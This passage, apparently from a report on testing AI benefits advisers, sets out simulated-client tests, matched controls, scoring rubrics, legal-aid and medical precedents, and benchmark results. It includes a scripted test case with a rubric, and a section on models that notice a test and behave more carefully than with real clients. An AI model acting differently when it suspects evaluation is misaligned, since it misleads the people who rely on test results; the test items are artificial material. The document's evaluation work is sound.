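Referring people to navigators and caseworkers also has drawbacks. Skilled ones are scarce, and an assistant that sent them every uncertain case would take up their time with questions it could have answered. Referral could also become a way to avoid blame, like the automatic advice to seek professional help that worries Askell and Carlsmith.

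The person who takes over from the assistant also has to be able to act, and the live-chat agents behind New York's WIC chatbot often couldn't. Nava suggested calling organisations to check that they were still operating before referring anyone to them. If the client agrees, the assistant should also make a warm handover by passing on a summary that the client has read and corrected.

Until someone accepts the case, the assistant should keep helping with anything that can't wait. If the legal aid office can't call back until Thursday but the client's benefits will stop unless she appeals by Wednesday, the assistant should explain the risk of debt and, if she still wants to appeal, help her send the request now.

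## How could an assistant be tested for these skills?

A developer who has told an AI assistant to look beyond a client's request can test whether it does by using a client who asks for one thing, needs another, and reveals that need only if the assistant asks. Multiple-choice questions can't test this, even ones as hard as the 770 SNAP questions that Gosciak and colleagues wrote, because each question already points to the issue that matters.

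### A test built from one case

The 67-year-old who wanted to appeal her SNAP award can become a simulated client, played from a script by an actor or a language model. She begins, "My SNAP letter came and it's only $66 a month. I'm on Social Security and I can't live on that. How do I appeal?" Social Security is the only clue to her age. The script fixes what she reveals after that:

| What the assistant asks about | What the client reveals |
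|---|---|
| Her age or household | She is 67 and lives alone |
| The award letter | It shows no medical deduction |
| "Anything else I should know?" | Nothing, except that she wants to appeal |
| How she manages her bills | She pays the pharmacy before she buys food |
| Medicines, treatment or travel to appointments | She spends $235 a month |
| Whether the agency knows about these costs | She has never mentioned them |

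The vague invitation doesn't help her, and it might not help a real client either. The agency calculated her award correctly from the information it had, but reporting the costs would raise the award to $156. The script also has to name a state, because this amount can vary by state.

Reviewers score the whole conversation:

| Credit | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Full (2 points) | Finds the unreported costs, explains that reporting them should raise her benefit, and makes clear that she can still appeal |
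| Partial (1 point) | Mentions the deduction without finding out whether it applies, or finds the costs but leaves out the reporting or the appeal |
| None (0 points) | Deals only with the appeal, or makes a harmful mistake, such as telling her she has no right to one |

Suppose one assistant accurately tells the client that she has 90 days to request a hearing and can do it by telephone. It adds, "People aged 60 or over can sometimes deduct medical costs," and the conversation ends there. This earns one point, because she would have to work out for herself that her taxi fares count and that she needs to report them.

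Another assistant replies, "You have 90 days to appeal, so there's time to check the award first. What do you spend each month on medicines and getting to appointments?" When she answers, it asks whether the agency knows about these costs. It then explains that reporting them today could add about $90 a month, and offers to help with the appeal as well. This earns two points. A reviewer who read only the opening replies might have preferred the first assistant, which answered the question more fully.

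### Why the test needs clients without the problem

The test also needs a matched control, a client who sends the same message and has the same letter. Medicaid pays for this client's treatment, however, and she spends only $10 a month on medicines, which is below the $35 threshold. An assistant gets full credit for helping her with the appeal, even if it asks about medical costs first, since her message and letter don't show them. It loses a point if it keeps asking after she has answered. It gets no credit if it tells her that reporting her costs will raise her benefit.

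Without the control, an assistant could score well by assuming that every older client has unreported costs. A second control could describe a client who has already told the agency about her costs, which would detect an assistant that has learned to steer everyone away from appeals.

Controls matter even more when hidden needs are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a hidden need. The assistant finds 70 of these needs, but also raises a false one in 20 percent of the other 900.

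| | Client has the need | Client doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assistant raises it | 70 | 180 |
| Assistant doesn't raise it | 30 | 720 |

The assistant raises a need 250 times and is right 70 times, or 28 percent of the time. A test of only clients with hidden needs would show a success rate of 70 percent and none of the false alarms. Even a test with equal numbers of each kind of client would overstate the assistant's accuracy, because 78 percent of the needs it raised would be real. Testers should report both error rates, then work out what they imply for the clients the assistant will serve.

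Whether 28 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If the 70 clients each gain $90 a month, they gain $6,300 a month in total, which seems worth a wasted minute for each of the other 180. But if the assistant sends those 180 people to a telephone line with a wait of 30 to 40 minutes, they will spend a total of 90 to 120 hours on hold without gaining anything. They may also ignore the assistant the next time it is right.

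### Actors sent to advisers

Researchers have tested human advisers in much the same way. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) describes a study, first published in 2001, in which "model clients" visited 45 legal aid providers in England. The clients were four people from acting and market research who learned invented problems and wrote down what the advisers told them. Experienced solicitors then judged the advice. The providers had agreed in their contracts to receive such visits but didn't know when to expect them.

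The researchers left out benefits problems because an adviser might call the benefits office and discover that the client's story was false. An AI assistant with access to agency records could expose a simulated client in the same way, so testers would also have to give it an invented case file.

*An Anatomy of Access* (Moorhead and Sherr, 2002) used the method on a larger scale, with 294 visits and calls to providers that didn't specialise in the client's problem. In one script, a landlord had threatened to evict a single mother who owed three months' rent because the council hadn't decided her Housing Benefit claim. She had to present this as an eviction problem, since advisers might otherwise have treated it as a benefits case.

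Of the 34 advisers who interviewed her, 33 told her that the landlord needed a court order. Only nine definitely told her how to get the benefit claim decided, which would have dealt with the cause of the arrears. Advisers who missed this had less excuse than those who miss a hidden need, because she asked about the claim, as her script required.

The model clients answered yes-or-no questions about the advice, but these could miss mistakes. One adviser correctly mentioned the court order but wrongly added that a judge would be sympathetic. If a landlord was owed more than two months' rent and had served the correct notice, the judge had no power to refuse the order. Across the three scripts, the expert reviewers looked at 50 cases in which providers had given advice without sending the client elsewhere, and thought that 40 percent of the action plans were likely to damage the client's interests.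 An AI test therefore also needs someone to look for harmful mistakes that the yes-or-no questions don't cover.

The model clients were poor judges of the advice. One praised an agency's respect, empathy and professionalism after an adviser gave her the wrong advice. Another was confused by advice the reviewer thought broadly sound, because the adviser read it out from a file in a disjointed way. An AI assistant could easily impress a client with wrong advice or confuse one with sound advice.

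The 2001 study also shows that testing only first interviews can be misleading. Agencies staffed mainly by nonlawyers did slightly worse than solicitors in the model-client visits, though the difference could have been due to chance. But when reviewers read 718 case files, they rated 41 percent of the nonlawyers' work above basic competence, compared with 24 percent of the solicitors'. Moorhead and colleagues note that volunteers were more likely to handle first interviews at these agencies, while paid specialists did the casework. A simulated conversation likewise can't show whether an assistant would keep helping after the benefits agency loses a document.

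### Hidden clues in the doctor's surgery

Medicine has a closer precedent for the matched control. In an American experiment from 2007 to 2009, actors posing as patients visited 111 doctors and hinted that something in their lives might be affecting their health. The researchers varied whether a doctor who followed up the hint would find a real complication, such as a lack of money or the need to care for someone.

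The doctors followed up 51 percent of the hints about patients' circumstances and 63 percent of the medical ones. They planned care without errors in 73 percent of the uncomplicated visits, but in only 22 percent of those where the patient's circumstances mattered. Navigators may do better, since such circumstances are central to their work. But they may not score perfectly either, so testers should give experienced navigators the same cases as the assistant.

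*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that, across 400 visits by actors, doctors who missed these clues were also more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatment, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs later used recordings of real appointments to give doctors feedback. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* reports that the program tracked how often doctors followed up on a clue and how often their care plans addressed the problem behind it. The SNAP test could also report these two measures separately, because an assistant that never asks about medical costs needs different training from one that asks but doesn't suggest reporting them.

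### What do existing AI tests measure?

OpenAI's HealthBench tests medical advice against criteria written by doctors. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but the models were still unreliable at seeking missing context and handling emergencies. Newer models may have improved on both. Still, the result is a good reason to report scores for asking questions separately, since a rising average can hide a lack of progress in that skill.

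Propel, which makes an app for people on SNAP, has written tests for its own work. *Building a SNAP LLM eval* (Propel, 2025) checks whether answers are easy to read, give a clear next step, and offer the client choices where these are more appropriate than advice. It also checks whether the model accounts for differences between states. For example, all applicants in Texas face an asset limit, but most in California don't (Willison, 2025, *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*).

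In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked roughly 45 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. Newer models did much better. The question is a simple test of whether a model notices missing information, because the answer depends partly on where the client lives, which she hasn't mentioned.

Propel also considered penalizing refusals more heavily than a general benchmark would, because a client who gets no answer may have to wait an hour on hold for the agency. That makes sense for questions about SNAP rules. But referring a client to an immigration lawyer shouldn't count as a refusal, or the test would discourage assistants from admitting their limits.

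Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the largest of these SNAP tests. It has 459 scenarios, averaging about seven criteria each, which SNAP experts validated. GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 decides which criteria the assistant has met. Published scores use 230 of the scenarios. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 77 percent of the criteria met, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 75 percent. GPT-6 Sol scored 57 percent, below the older GPT-5.5's 61 percent, so a newer model isn't always better at advising on benefits.

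An assistant could meet six of seven criteria and miss the one that would have saved someone's benefits, so these percentages don't measure the share of clients who got good advice. Vals AI says it would like to classify questions by how much is at stake, which would help.

Without web search, models met an average of 28 percent of the criteria in a single reply and 53 percent in a conversation. Vals AI attributes the higher score to the models' ability to ask follow-up questions, as a caseworker would. That may be part of the reason, but in the sample conversation on its website, the client asks a series of questions and the assistant asks none. The client's questions give the assistant more chances to meet the criteria.

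The client's instructions in that example are also a problem. She wants to know how long unused benefits will stay on her card in Missouri. Her instructions list points that a good answer should contain, including the exact time limit, rather than facts about her life. A language model playing her could end up steering the assistant towards those points. Other scenarios give the client personal facts, such as the size of a work bonus, so this may not affect every result. In Vals AI's first version of the benchmark, conversation added only about seven points, which suggests the size of the gain depends heavily on how the test is set up.

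To measure whether an assistant asks good questions, testers should give the simulated client only what a real client would know. They should also read a sample of the conversations to make sure the client didn't volunteer the hidden facts.

### Do simulated clients predict what real people will do?

The best evidence comes from a UK trial with 1,298 people. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave each person a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

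When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent of cases. These people did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between the person and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out important details, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. A benefits test should therefore end by asking the client what she plans to do next. If she still intends only to appeal, the assistant's explanation of the medical deduction hasn't helped her, even if it was excellent.

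Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with language models, which held 300 conversations with the same assistants. The simulated users did much better, naming a relevant condition in 61 percent of cases. Their choices also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

The simulated users' scores also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. If they had predicted people's scores perfectly, people would have scored ten points higher on any scenario where simulated users scored ten points higher, giving a regression coefficient of 1. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing what to do, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition, where there was no sign of a relationship. With only ten scenarios per assistant, the estimates are uncertain enough to allow for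 a modest link, but not a close one.

The assistants dated from 2024, and better ones might ask for the missing details. The simulated users also had the whole scenario and no script limiting what they revealed, so a simulated client who mentions her pharmacy bills only when asked might be more realistic. However, the human participants weren't ill and had a written description of their symptoms, while a real benefits client first has to recognise which facts about her own life matter. The gap between simulated and real clients could therefore be even wider in benefits work.

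Simulated clients are still an inexpensive way to catch obvious failures. If an assistant misses a client's medical costs even when the client answers every direct question, it probably isn't ready for real clients. But before using simulations to choose between assistants, testers should give the same cases to people who have claimed benefits and check whether the results match, case by case. They should also run each case many times. In the Oxford trial, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the same model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

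### When experts disagree and rules change

Two navigators may score the same conversation differently. They can settle some disagreements by looking up a rule, such as whether taxi fares count as medical costs. But there may be no rule for deciding whether a fourth question about the client's health was thorough or intrusive. In that case, the testers could rewrite the rubric to settle the point or report both scores, since averaging them would hide a choice about how assistants should treat people.

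To address disagreement between reviewers, Moorhead and colleagues chose seven from 170 applicants, trained them for two days and had a second reviewer mark about a quarter of the files. All seven were solicitors, because the researchers wanted a standard qualification. A benefits test should also use experienced navigators and people who have been clients, because they may notice different faults.

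Using a language model as the judge makes scoring cheaper but adds another source of error. Vals AI's judge agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6 percent of 124 criteria. It failed 15 the experts passed and passed seven they failed, so it may be slightly too strict. Whether 80.6 percent is good depends on how often two experts would agree. Either way, a two-point lead on the benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better, especially when the judge and the leading models come from the same company.

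The correct answer can also change after the experts write it down. In the Missouri example, according to the rubric, the state removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the client has used her card. The assistant found that federal rules also allowed states to count from a client's last card use, and that the government had been urging states to stop doing this. It couldn't confirm which method Missouri used, so it advised her to plan for the stricter one. That advice was sensible, but it might earn little credit under a rubric that requires the exact rule.

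Every test case should therefore have a state, a date and a source, and someone has to check it when the rules change. The $66 and $156 in the worked test hold only until September 2027. The need to ask about medical costs will probably last longer, which is another reason to score whether the assistant asks about them separately from the calculation.

Testers could also run the same case before and after a rule change to see whether the assistant keeps up. Vals AI's experts found that models did worse on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility than on new exceptions to the work requirements. They suspect the models had learned more about the work requirements because people had written more about them online.

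### What if the assistant suspects a test?

AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. An assistant that detects signs of a test may ask more careful questions than it would ask a real client. People also take more care when they suspect a test, which is why Moorhead and Sherr didn't warn individual providers before a visit.

A simulated client can be easy to recognize as a test if she writes too neatly or is always hiding something. Testers can make the simulation more realistic by using the spelling and phrasing of real clients, with their permission, and by including many ordinary requests with nothing hidden. They should also keep the cases private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

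None of this guarantees that the assistant won't guess it is being tested, so testers also need to compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use. Suppose it asks 80 percent of older simulated clients about their medical costs but only 40 percent of similar real clients who agreed to let researchers read their conversations. The test score is then probably too high, whether the assistant recognised the test or the simulated clients were easier to talk to.

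### A trial with real clients

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that clients end up with more money for food. That would take a trial in which researchers randomly assign people who ask for help to an AI assistant, a navigator, or a navigator who uses the assistant. In the third group, the navigator could hold the conversation while the assistant suggests what to ask. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* describes a similar tool in medicine. Patients answer seven questions before an appointment, and the software adds any relevant facts about their lives to the doctor's notes.

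The trial should measure four things:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Benefits received and kept | Agency records of the amount each client received over the following year, and whether they renewed their claim |
| Wrong advice | Expert review of a random sample of cases, along with any overpayments the agency reclaims |
| Time | Minutes spent by the client and the navigator, including calls to the agency |
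| The client's own judgement | Interviews after the conversation and again after the agency's decision |

The researchers should also phone a sample from every group and go through a list of common problems, as Moorhead and Robinson did. Otherwise, they wouldn't learn about needs that both the assistant and the navigator had missed. For the expert reviews, someone could rewrite the advice from each case in the same plain style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had given it.

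Clients must be able to leave the assistant and speak to a person, particularly if they are in danger or about to miss a deadline. The researchers should still count clients who switch as part of the assistant's group. Moving the hardest cases to the navigators' results would make the assistant look better than it was.

Navigators who use the assistant on some days may remember its questions on others, so it would be better for each navigator to work in only one group. If 60 percent of the navigators' clients were still receiving benefits after a year, the trial would need roughly 1,000 clients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference. It would need more if results varied a lot between navigators.

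An assistant that did worse than navigators might still help people who can't reach a navigator. To find out, the researchers could add a group that gets only the agency's ordinary information, as in the Pennsylvania trial. This would be easiest to justify where there are too few navigators and some people would go without help anyway.

To learn what clients themselves think, researchers could ask in the first interview whether the client felt rushed, whether any question made her uncomfortable and what she planned to do next. After the agency's decision, they could ask whether things turned out as the helper led her to expect, and whether she would go back to the same helper.
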